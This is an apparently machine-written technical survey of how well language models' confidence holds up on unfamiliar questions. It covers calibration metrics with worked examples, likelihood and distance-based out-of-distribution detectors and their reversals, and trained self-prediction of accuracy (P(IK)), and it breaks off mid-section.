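# How well language models' confidence holds up beyond their training data, and whether they can tell novelty from recombination

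## What calibration, training distribution and novelty mean, and how each is measured

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its developers train it to predict each next piece of text in a very large collection of documents, called the pretraining corpus, and usually train it further to follow instructions. The finished model answers many questions that the corpus does not answer directly, but it gets some of them wrong, in the same fluent prose as its correct answers. Users therefore need an indication of how likely an answer is to be right. Researchers call this indication the model's confidence and express it as a number between 0 and 1. Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the answers are right, so that 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct.

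Calibration matters most when a reader cannot easily check the answer. Many of these cases lie at the edge of the training data, such as questions about obscure people, events after the newest document in the corpus, and unsolved problems. There, it can also be unclear whether a model's sentence, research idea or proof is new, reproduced, or assembled from parts that other people wrote. "New" and "out of distribution" each have several meanings in this literature, and a finding that uses one meaning may not hold for another.

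### From next-word probabilities to a confidence

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the network computes a score $z_k$ for every token $k$ in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The system picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole answer $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_L$, given a prompt $x$, is the product of the step probabilities:

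$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(y_l \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{l-1})$$

The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability in its context. With logarithms to base 2, a token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/100 has about 6.6 bits. Pretraining lowers the average surprisal of the tokens that come next in the corpus. *Uncertainty in Language Models* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists the summed surprisal of an answer among the common measures of uncertainty. Since a longer answer adds more terms to the sum, many researchers divide by the number of tokens.

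Nearly all methods for turning these quantities into a confidence belong to three families. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 methods, of which 10 use token probabilities, 13 use agreement among repeated answers, and 4 ask the model to state its confidence as a number.

Token probabilities are the most direct measure of confidence. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter "B" is the model's confidence in answer B. Free text is harder because the model splits its probability among phrasings such as "Canberra" and "It's Canberra". Each phrasing can therefore be improbable even if the model almost always names Canberra. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) argue in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that token probabilities measure uncertainty about how to express a claim, while users want to know how uncertain the model is about the claim itself.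 One way to avoid this problem is a score called P(True). The researcher shows the model the question and its own answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and takes the probability of the token for "true". *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the model chooses between lettered options and the log-probability of the letter for "True" is the confidence.

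Token probabilities also depend heavily on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers that five open models had given on four question sets, kept them unchanged, and varied only the preceding text. The average token score (the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities) was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Neither number is the model's "real" confidence, so a reported token confidence means little without the prompt.

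Verbalized confidence is a probability or a phrase of certainty that the model writes when asked, such as "85%" or "fairly sure". It needs no access to the network's internals, so it suits commercial models that people can reach only through a text interface. But the number is generated text, and may depend on things other than the chance of being right. When Kim and Kang gave models an answer to rate, the models gave the correct reference answer only 0.056 more confidence on average than another model's plausible wrong answer, and gave both the same number in 46% of pairs. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, kept the answers fixed and reworded the request for confidence without changing its meaning. The scores moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, enough to move between 4% and 9% of the answers across a threshold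 of 0.8. The study is small, with 99 questions and two models, but its results are consistent with Kim and Kang's.

The remaining methods sample many answers to the same question. The answers vary, and the confidence is the share that match the most common one. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, drew 50 answers per question and used a second model to group them by meaning. Using the same 50 answers both to identify the most common answer and to measure its share would overstate that share on average, because the answer that comes out most common tends to be one that chance has favoured. They removed this bias by identifying the answer on one half of the samples and measuring its share on the other half. When the top answers are nearly tied, though, the one identified may not be the one the model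 is most likely to give, which lowers the estimate.

Repeated sampling measures output consistency, which is how concentrated the answers are on one option, whether or not that option is right. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6's answers agreed with one another 83.5% of the time on average, but its most common answer was right 48.2% of the time. Meyer and colleagues found that for four of DeepSeek Flash's nine wrong answers and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight, three further samples all repeated the mistake. More samples would not have helped much in those cases, since they would come from the same network and share its errors.

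### Three measures and a worked example

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard definition of perfect calibration. If $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the right answer and $\hat{P}$ the confidence, then

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

A finite test never has enough answers at each exact value of $p$, so in practice researchers sort the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins, weighted by bin size. With $n$ answers in $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

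$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr|$$

where acc is the share of right answers in the bin and conf is the average confidence. Ten bins of equal width are a common choice.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

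$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (c_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. Brier (1950) introduced the score for weather forecasting in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. He added up the squared errors for every possible outcome, such as both rain and no rain, so for two outcomes the original score is twice the modern one and runs from 0 to 2.

AUROC (the area under a curve called the receiver operating characteristic) measures ranking. It is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For confidence, the positive cases are the $n_+$ right answers and the negative cases the $n_-$ wrong ones, and ties count one half:

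$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-} \sum_{i \,\text{right}} \; \sum_{j \,\text{wrong}} \Bigl( \mathbf{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2} \mathbf{1}[c_i = c_j] \Bigr)$$

A value of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, 0.5 means that confidence separates right from wrong answers no better than chance, and a value below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to have higher confidence than right ones.

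Suppose a model answers 100 questions on familiar subjects at 90% confidence and gets 90 right. It answers 50 questions on unfamiliar subjects at 80% confidence and gets 30 right, which is 60%. The familiar answers are perfectly calibrated and the unfamiliar ones are 20 points overconfident. Pooling them gives

$$\text{ECE} = \frac{100}{150} \, |0.90 - 0.90| + \frac{50}{150} \, |0.60 - 0.80| \approx 0.067$$

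| Answers | Confidence | Right | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 familiar | 90% | 90 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 50 unfamiliar | 80% | 30 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| All 150 | 90% or 80% | 120 | 0.067 | 0.153 | 0.71 |
| All 150, constant confidence | 80% | 120 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.50 |

The pooled ECE is only 0.07, but the error on the unfamiliar questions is three times as large. The pooled figure depends heavily on the mix of questions in the test. If the test had 1,000 familiar questions instead of 100, with the same accuracy and confidence in each group, the pooled ECE would fall to about 0.01, even though the model would be just as badly calibrated on the unfamiliar questions. Measuring calibration on unfamiliar questions therefore requires scoring them separately.

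In the last row of the table, the model states 80% confidence on every question, which equals its base rate of correct answers (120 of 150). All the answers fall into one bin, where confidence matches accuracy, so the ECE is zero. But every comparison of a right answer with a wrong one is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. The calibration is perfect overall because two errors cancel. The stated confidence is 10 points too low on the 100 familiar questions and 20 points too high on the 50 unfamiliar ones.

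Brier saw the same thing in rain forecasts. If it rains on 3 occasions out of 10, a forecaster who can't tell which occasions will be rainy gets the best score by forecasting 30% each time. That scores 0.42 on the original scale, where lower is better, while the actual forecasts in the example score 0.19. Brier concluded that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies does not by itself show how useful the forecasts are.

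The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, but it can't show which of them is responsible for a poor score. On the 50 unfamiliar questions, a constant confidence of 60% would have scored $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. The model's constant 80% scores 0.28, and the extra 0.04 is the square of its 20-point overconfidence. Over all 150 questions, the model's two confidence levels score 0.153, only slightly better than the 0.160 it would have scored with 80% confidence on every question.

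AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the answers, so halving every confidence would leave it unchanged. In Kim and Kang's experiment, AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757 when they computed the token score with the original prompt instead of the bare question. The preceding text had therefore changed the order of the answers as well as the scale of the scores, which is more troubling than a change in averages alone. The verbalized confidence for those answers had an AUROC of 0.702, between those of the two token scores.

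Grading mistakes affect all three measures. If a grader marks a confident right answer wrong, the model appears overconfident. Meyer and colleagues checked by hand every answer that automatic matching had marked wrong and found seven right answers, such as a name with the first name left out. Graders that score answers by their similarity to a reference also need a cut-off for "right", and Huang and colleagues showed that the choice of cut-off can change which confidence measure looks best. In their test of GPT-3.5, summed surprisal looked worse than the competing measures when the cut-off was below 0.2 and best when it was above 0.8.

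### Why training might produce calibration, and where the argument stops

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation, based on the training objective, of why predicting text could give a model useful confidence in its answers. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on one answer for a certain class of questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Treating the outcome as right or wrong and using natural logarithms, its average loss on those questions is $-(0.6 \ln 0.7 + 0.4 \ln 0.3) \approx 0.696$. Lowering the 70% to 60% reduces the loss to about 0.673. Training adjusts the model to reduce loss, so a well-trained model should already have made such corrections where they are easy.

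The correction is easy only if the network can work out, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to end up with each answer. It can plausibly do this for a capital city, but much less well for a long calculation. In more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics, Nakkiran and colleagues found that agreement-based confidence was well calibrated for nearly all models that had only been pretrained and that answered directly. Models further trained to follow instructions were often overconfident, and reasoning step by step worsened calibration on the mathematics problems.

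Guo and colleagues had earlier found that the same objective can also make calibration worse. Once their image classifiers labelled almost every training example correctly, training could still reduce the loss by raising confidence, which left the classifiers overconfident on new images. The two findings are compatible because low loss on new data from the same source favours calibration, but low loss on examples the network has already fitted does not necessarily do so.

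Both concern a stated distribution of questions and guarantee nothing outside it. Nakkiran and colleagues' argument applies to questions like those in the training data, and it extends to a particular test set only if questions of that kind make up a reasonably large part of the data. For a topic that appears only twice in the corpus, correcting the model's confidence would reduce the total loss by almost nothing, so training is unlikely to produce that correction unless one learned elsewhere happens to apply. This is a theoretical reason to expect miscalibration at the edge of the training data, but it doesn't establish how large the miscalibration is.

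### Three meanings of "out of distribution"

"Out of distribution" means unlike some reference set of data, and everything depends on which set.

The reference set may be the pretraining corpus. A question about the mayor of a small town in 1911 is then out of distribution if the corpus rarely or never mentions the mayor. Most developers do not publish their corpora, so outsiders can seldom check how often a subject appears. Researchers often use substitutes, such as the popularity of the person or place in the question.

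In much of the calibration literature, the reference set is instead the data used to train a confidence estimator. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to write a confidence after its answers, using about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems. The target for each problem was the model's actual accuracy on problems of that type. They then tested the confidences on two other sets, one of multiplication and division problems and one of questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime below 208. GPT-3's median accuracy was 21% on the training problems and 65% on the questions with several right answers, so a good estimator had to be more confident on these unfamiliar questions. GPT-3 partly managed this, with a Brier score of 0.220 against 0.341 for a constant confidence fitted to the training problems, but it remained underconfident. On multiplication and division it scored 0.155,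 no better than the constant's 0.153.

Primes and multiplication are not rare in pretraining text. That experiment tested a shift away from the estimator's 10,000 problems, so its moderate success is not evidence about subjects absent from the model's own training data. The same caution applies to more recent results. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a fine-tuning method called CalibSFT cut the ECE of confidence estimates based on repeated samples from 0.176 to 0.097 on test data like the estimator's training data, and from 0.305 to 0.182 on other data. After fine-tuning, the error was still about twice as high on the other data.

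The third usage concerns time. A model's training cutoff is the date after which its corpus contains no text. A question about the result of a later election is out of distribution in the sense that the model cannot have learned the answer, even if the corpus discusses the candidates at length. The model can still forecast the result, and its forecast may be well calibrated. With a search tool, it may not need to forecast, because the tool can put a report of the result into the prompt.

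A question can have one of these properties without the others. The 1911 mayor predates any training cutoff but may be absent from the corpus. Next year's football champion postdates the cutoff, though the corpus probably contains millions of words about the clubs. A routine division problem is familiar to the model but new to an estimator trained only on sums.

### Corpus novelty, world novelty and recombination

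Like the unfamiliarity of a question, the novelty of an output is relative to a reference set. An output has corpus novelty if neither it nor anything close to it occurs in the model's training data. It has world novelty if nobody already knows the idea or result, whether or not it has been published.

A proof can have corpus novelty without world novelty. Suppose a mathematician proves a lemma in 1962 and publishes it in a journal that nobody has digitised, and a model whose corpus contains no trace of the lemma later works out the same proof.

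An idea can also be new to the world even though it was in the training data. For example, a corpus might include a million formulas that a program generated and nobody has ever read. If one of them states an important identity, a model could reproduce it for a mathematician who is the first person to see what it means. So neither world novelty nor corpus novelty guarantees the other.

Whether a text has corpus novelty depends on what counts as "anything close to it". Exact matching is too weak a test. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ sequences of 20 tokens, and a corpus of ten trillion tokens contains at most $10^{13}$ of them, so almost any paraphrase of a familiar sentence can pass as new. A looser standard catches paraphrases but can also exclude real advances. For example, a known algorithm with one changed constant may look nearly identical to the published version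 yet run faster than anything before it. World novelty is also hard to test because nobody has a list of everything people know. A literature search can show that a result is old, but failing to find the result makes novelty more likely without proving it.

Recombination is an output assembled from elements that are each present in the training data. Such an output can still be new, although people often say "it only recombines" to deny that something is. A thousand known lemmas form 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million triples, and no literature has explored more than a small part of them. If two lemmas have never appeared together and their combination proves an open conjecture, the proof is a recombination that is both absent from the corpus and new to the world. If recombination ruled out novelty, no English sentence or formal proof written by a person would be new either, because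 every sentence recombines known words and every formal proof recombines axioms and rules of inference. A useful claim about recombination has to state how large the elements are, because a proof that joins two published theorems in one step differs from one that takes only definitions from the literature.

The probabilities a model assigns to tokens as it writes don't directly measure any of these properties. Surprisal measures how improbable a token is under the model, given its context. A model that has learned to add may produce the right digits of a long sum with very low surprisal, even if that sum appears nowhere in the corpus. It may also assign high surprisal to the familiar opening line of a well-known poem if the poem is requested under an odd heading. Only experiments can settle whether some score still follows novelty closely enough to be useful.

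We can then measure two things. The first is whether confidence tracks correctness at the edge of the training data, in each of the three senses of edge. This requires questions whose answers can be graded reliably, with ECE, Brier score and AUROC computed on the unfamiliar questions alone. The second is whether any signal in a model's outputs or internal activations tracks novelty. AUROC also works here, with new outputs as the positive cases and old ones as the negative cases, provided that someone has independently established which outputs are new.

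Good calibration on unfamiliar questions does not guarantee the ability to recognize them as unfamiliar, or vice versa. In the example with 150 questions, the model stated 90% confidence on every familiar question and 80% on every unfamiliar one. Its confidence therefore separated the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but was 20 points too high on the unfamiliar questions. If the model had stated 60% on those 50 questions, it would have been perfectly calibrated on them, but it could have arrived at that figure because they looked difficult, without any signal that they were unfamiliar.

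## Likelihood and distance scores that rank unfamiliar inputs as familiar

A model of reference data seems to offer an easy way to recognize inputs that don't belong with those data. The model assigns each input a likelihood, which is a probability or, for continuous data such as images, a probability density. An unfamiliar input should get a low likelihood. Another version treats each input as a point in a space of measurements, where an unfamiliar input should lie far from the reference points. Bishop proposed the likelihood version for neural networks in 1994 and advised distrusting a network's prediction wherever the density of its training inputs is low. Both versions need examples only of familiar inputs, a large advantage because nobody can collect examples of everything unfamiliar.

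### House numbers more likely than the training photographs

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested likelihood scores on image models in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained Glow, a network that computes the exact density of an image, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. On average, Glow assigned higher likelihoods to images from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, than to unseen CIFAR-10 photographs. They measured this in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. The CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389. With 3,072 values per image, the average log-likelihood of the house numbers was about 3,300 bits higher.

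The reversal also appeared in two other kinds of model, one of which, PixelCNN, predicts an image one pixel value at a time, much as a language model predicts tokens. Models trained on pictures of clothing also gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to clothing. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models didn't help. The effect ran in only one direction, though, since a model trained on house numbers gave the CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood than house numbers.

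Nalisnick and colleagues traced the asymmetry to the spread of the pixel values. The two collections have roughly the same average image, but the house numbers vary less around it, so they "sit inside" the photographs. Using a quadratic approximation to the log-likelihood, the researchers showed that a restricted version of Glow should favour the house numbers whatever its parameters. They could also raise an image's likelihood by moving its pixels towards mid-grey. Images of a uniform colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

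### The likeliest point in 1,000 dimensions

A standard normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions has the same property and is simple enough to work out by hand. Each point $x$ has 1,000 independent coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1, and its density is

$$p(x) = (2\pi)^{-500} \, e^{-\|x\|^2/2}$$

The density depends only on the distance $\|x\|$ from the origin and is highest at the origin. The squared distance of a sample is the sum of 1,000 squared coordinates that average 1 each, so it averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. Samples therefore lie near radius $\sqrt{1000} \approx 31.6$, with about 95% between 30.2 and 33.0. The density at radius $\sqrt{1000}$ is $e^{-500}$, or about $10^{-217}$, times the density at the origin.

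Samples nevertheless fall far from the origin because very little volume lies near it. The volume of a ball grows with the thousandth power of its radius, so a ball of radius 15.8 has $2^{-1000}$ of the volume of one of radius 31.6. As the radius increases, the gain in volume outweighs the loss in density until about 31.6. The origin has the highest density but never occurs as a sample in practice, so a detector that flags low density would rank it as more normal than every real sample.

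Long sequences of discrete tokens, such as text, behave in the same way. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads. That sequence is about $10^{70}$ times as probable as any particular sequence with 600 heads, yet nobody will ever see it. A language model can likewise give monotonous text a higher likelihood than ordinary prose. This is a reason to be cautious about using raw likelihood as evidence that a text was in the training data, or surprisal as a measure of creative novelty.

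### Likelihood ratios and typicality

One correction is to compare likelihoods from two models. Ren and colleagues (2019) trained a second model on perturbed reference data, so that it captured mainly the background, and scored inputs by the ratio of the two likelihoods. An input that is likely only because it is plain should be likely under both models, so the ratio should not raise its score.

The other main correction starts from the shell. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed flagging inputs whose likelihood is unusual in either direction. For a batch of $M$ inputs, their score is

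$$\hat{\epsilon} = \left| \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - H \right|$$

where $H$ is the average of $-\log p$ over the training data. The test flags the batch when the score exceeds a threshold set with held-out familiar data. For the Glow model of CIFAR-10, it flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and every batch of ten, with about 1% false alarms. It failed for a PixelCNN trained on clothing, where it flagged about 1% of batches of 25 images from notMNIST, a set of letters. The likelihoods of the clothing and the letters overlapped almost completely, so no test based on them alone could have worked. The dependence on batches is also a drawback for anyone who wants to assess a single input.

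*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty* (2022) combines typicality with a measure of how badly a model reproduces the input. However, *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) notes that typicality is hard to extend beyond simple distributions, such as those with independent components.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that even for the normal distribution, whether a point is typical depends on the property one checks. The average of a sample's 1,000 coordinates is close to 0, with a standard deviation of 0.03, so the origin looks ordinary when judged by its average instead of its radius. The point whose coordinates all equal 1 has the typical radius of 31.6, but its average is more than 30 standard deviations too high.

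### Distances between a language model's activations

Distance scores avoid estimating the likelihood of a whole input. The most common one is the Mahalanobis distance, which is the square root of

$$q(z) = (z - \mu)^\top P \, (z - \mu)$$

where $z$ is the input's vector of measurements, $\mu$ is the mean of the reference points and $P$ is the inverse of their covariance matrix. The matrix rescales each direction by how much the reference points vary along it, so a given deviation counts for more where they vary little. For the standard normal distribution, the Mahalanobis distance is simply the radius, and it again ranks the origin as the most familiar point.

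In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) examined such a score in language models, mainly Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. Saghir recorded nine features of the model's activations as it read each text, such as how much the activations changed direction from one layer to the next and how widely they varied across tokens. For each task, the score measured a text's distance from a reference set of 200 to 250 normal texts, and a larger distance was supposed to mean a more anomalous text. The anomalies were toxic messages to chatbots, attempts to bypass a model's safety rules ("jailbreaks"), hateful tweets and spam text messages.

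The reference set here, as Saghir states, is the normal messages in a deployment, not the pretraining data, which probably contain plenty of spam and hate speech. The study therefore can't show whether a model recognizes subjects absent from its training data.

Part of the apparent success came from text length. Spam messages averaged more than twice the length of normal ones. A competing score, which combines the spread of the token activations with their drift between layers, had an AUROC of 0.919 on spam. When Saghir compared equal numbers of spam and normal messages within each length range, it fell to 0.530. The matching kept only 30% of the messages, so the lower figure applies to the lengths that both groups share. Still, there is little evidence that the score detected anything about spam other than length. The AUROC of the nine-feature distance changed little, from 0.828 before matching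 to 0.848 after.

On other tasks, that distance ranked texts backward. For held-out hate-speech inputs of matched length, the distance score reached an AUROC of 0.444, while a linear classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.644 using the same features. The features therefore contained some information about which tweets were hateful, though not much. Reversing the distance score would give 0.556, but knowing to reverse it requires labelled examples.

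### A farther centre and a tighter spread

The reversal is surprising because the hateful tweets were, as a group, farther from the reference than the normal ones. The explanation comes from splitting the mean squared distance into two parts. Let a group of points have centre $\nu$ and covariance matrix $C$. Writing $z - \mu$ as $(z - \nu) + (\nu - \mu)$ and multiplying out gives

$$q(z) = (z-\nu)^\top P (z-\nu) + 2(\nu-\mu)^\top P (z-\nu) + (\nu-\mu)^\top P (\nu-\mu)$$

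Now average over the group. The middle term vanishes because deviations from a group's own centre average to zero, and the first term becomes the trace of $PC$, the sum of that matrix's diagonal entries. This leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[q(z)] = \underbrace{(\nu-\mu)^\top P (\nu-\mu)}_{\text{centre}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{tr}(PC)}_{\text{spread}}$$

A group with a distant centre can therefore still lie closer to the reference mean on average if its points are tightly packed. In the 1,000-dimensional example, the reference samples have a centre term of 0 and a spread term of 1,000. Suppose a foreign group is centred 10 units from the origin, with a standard deviation of 0.9 in each coordinate. Its centre term is 100 and its spread term is 810, which total 910. The distance score would have an AUROC of about 0.07, meaning that it would rank a foreign sample as closer than a reference sample about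 93% of the time. A classifier that used position along the line between the two centres would separate the groups almost without error.

For Saghir's held-out texts, the differences between the anomalous and the normal group were as follows.

| Task | Centre term | Spread term | Mean squared distance | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | +0.4 | −2.1 | −1.7 | 0.444 |
| Toxic chat | +0.7 | −2.4 | −1.7 | 0.457 |
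| Jailbreaks | +4.1 | −1.1 | +3.0 | 0.657 |
| Spam | +5.1 | +4.3 | +9.4 | 0.742 |

The signs agree in all four rows, but the split doesn't guarantee this, because AUROC compares individual points, not averages. Saghir tested the role of spread by moving the anomalous points towards or away from their centre until both groups had equal spread terms. The AUROC rose to 0.545 on hate speech and 0.572 on toxic chat, but fell to 0.636 on spam, where the wide spread had raised it. Because the adjustment uses the labels, researchers can use it to diagnose a score but not to fix one in use.

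Two further datasets showed the reversal, with an AUROC of 0.467 on toxic web comments and 0.435 on ironic tweets. The reversal did not replicate in ten other evaluations. Five had AUROCs clearly above chance, including 0.792 for encyclopedia topics and 0.711 for prompt injection (instructions hidden in a model's input), and five were inconclusive. The toxic-chat result in the table is compatible with chance, since its 95% interval runs from 0.374 to 0.540. The reversals are milder than those in the image models, and the largest language model in the study had only 4 billion parameters. The evidence supports only the conclusion that a distance score can rank unfamiliar inputs as familiar on a particular task, so it needs checking against labelled examples.

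### Whether detection methods answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues argue that changing the score would not fix the underlying problem. Distance methods measure whether an input's features are unusual, and uncertainty methods measure how uncertain a classifier is about its label. Neither tests whether the input comes from a different distribution. The researchers trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, so their features overlapped, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537.

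Their language example uses BART, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar examples, four uncertainty scores also accepted at least 95% of the examples from a dataset built on image captions. The scores failed to detect the new source of data, but BART's confidence could still be justified, because the task is the same in both datasets and BART may well judge the caption examples correctly.

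Likelihood has a similar gap. By Bayes' rule, the odds that $x$ is foreign depend on the ratio $p(x \mid \text{foreign}) / p(x)$, and a model of the reference data supplies only the denominator. Suppose the reference and foreign values follow normal distributions with variance 1 and means of 0 and 2, respectively. A low-density detector treats −2 and 2 as equally suspicious, but 2 is about seven times as likely to come from the foreign group, while −2 is about 400 times as likely to come from the reference group. Even with a perfect model of the reference data, the detector's AUROC is 0.86, against 0.92 for ranking by $x$, because the detector has no information about the foreign data.

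This argument rules out a score that works for every kind of unfamiliar input, but several useful scores exist for particular kinds. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) represented texts as embeddings, vectors that a network computes to capture meaning. Embeddings of 10,000 safe prompts formed a hollow shell around their mean, much like the normal distribution's, and the Mahalanobis distance separated them from toxic texts with an AUROC of 0.944. Their full method, which compares each text with its nearest neighbours among safe prompts, scored above 0.9 on all six toxicity and hate-speech datasets.

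But the safe texts in those tests were instructions to a chatbot, while many of the toxic ones were tweets or web comments, so differences in style and length may account for part of the result. On XSTest, whose harmful prompts are short and worded much like ordinary questions, the two versions of the method scored only 0.58 and 0.68. In the same comparison, several older scores usually ranked toxic texts as more familiar than safe ones, and one had an AUROC of 0.106 on a hate-speech dataset.

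In Saghir's own comparisons, detection performance varied widely by task. The average distance to the ten nearest reference texts, computed from the model's last layer, had an AUROC of 0.904 when the reference was world news and the anomalies were sports news. On toxic chat, the AUROC for the same kind of score was 0.302. Li and colleagues also report improvements from pretraining on broader data and from training a classifier to be uncertain about sample foreign images. Uncertainty training improved detection on most datasets with new classes, but it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of familiar classes.

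Scores designed to detect unfamiliar inputs can also help tell right answers from wrong ones. In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) adapted two of them to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that answered commonsense questions. The scores measure how strongly the network's last layer favours the chosen token over the alternatives. They reached AUROCs of 0.661 and 0.692, against 0.632 for perplexity, a confidence measure based on the answer's average surprisal. This modest gain in predicting errors doesn't show that the questions were unfamiliar to the model.

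Both scores originally required the average of the network's features over its training data. Liu and colleagues replaced that average with a value calculated from the network's weights, because a whole training corpus is too large to process even when it is public. Researchers can therefore rarely measure an input's distance from the pretraining data itself.

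## Models trained to predict their own accuracy

Researchers can train a model to predict whether it will answer a question correctly. They collect questions with known answers, record how often the model gets each one right, and use those rates as training targets. Likelihood and distance scores measure how unusual a question is, and they lack this information about the model's mistakes. However, the training questions cover only some kinds of question, and people want to use the resulting confidence estimates on other kinds. In these experiments, "out of distribution" means unlike the questions used for confidence training.

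### P(IK), a confidence given before the answer

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. P(IK) depends only on the question and any accompanying text, unlike P(True), which rates an answer the model has already written.

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic sampled 30 answers to each question in TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. If 20 were right, they put 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" in the training data. They then fine-tuned the whole model to predict the labels, along with a small added output that takes the activations at the end of the question as input.

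P(IK) was well calibrated on new trivia questions. To see how well it worked on other tasks, Kadavath and colleagues tested two versions of their largest model, which has 52 billion parameters. They trained one version only on trivia and the other on trivia, arithmetic, writing Python functions, and LAMBADA, in which the model supplies the last word of a passage. Neither version was trained on the fifth task, GSM8K, which consists of school math word problems.

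| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

The trivia-trained version ranked arithmetic problems by its chance of answering correctly even better than it ranked trivia questions, but its Brier score was worse on arithmetic, so the ranking transferred better than the calibration. On LAMBADA, it assigned low confidence to nearly every passage, and its Brier score of 0.431 was far worse than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 50% would give.

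On the new tasks, the trivia-trained models were mostly underconfident. Training on four tasks improved calibration on GSM8K but shifted the model from mostly underconfident to overconfident. The direction of the error therefore depends on the training questions, so always raising or always lowering confidence on unfamiliar tasks would not remove it.

A model's P(IK) might measure only how hard a question is for models in general, rather than what that model knows. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two 12-billion-parameter models pretrained on different data. On questions that only the first model answered correctly, its P(IK) averaged 0.463 and the second model's averaged 0.409. On questions that only the second answered correctly, the first averaged 0.408 and the second 0.477. Each model was more confident on the questions that it alone answered correctly, but only by 0.05 to 0.07.

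P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt, although training used questions without source material. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers added an encyclopedia article containing the answer. This increase is hard to explain if P(IK) measures only the general difficulty of the question.

### Accuracy on nearby questions, consistency on distant ones

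Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, examined what this kind of training teaches. They trained ten open models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions that the models answered without any written reasoning. With $M$ options, a model assigns probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_M$ to the option letters. Its accuracy on a question is the probability it gives the right option. Output consistency is

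$$\text{Con} = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log M}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j \log p_j$$

where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one.

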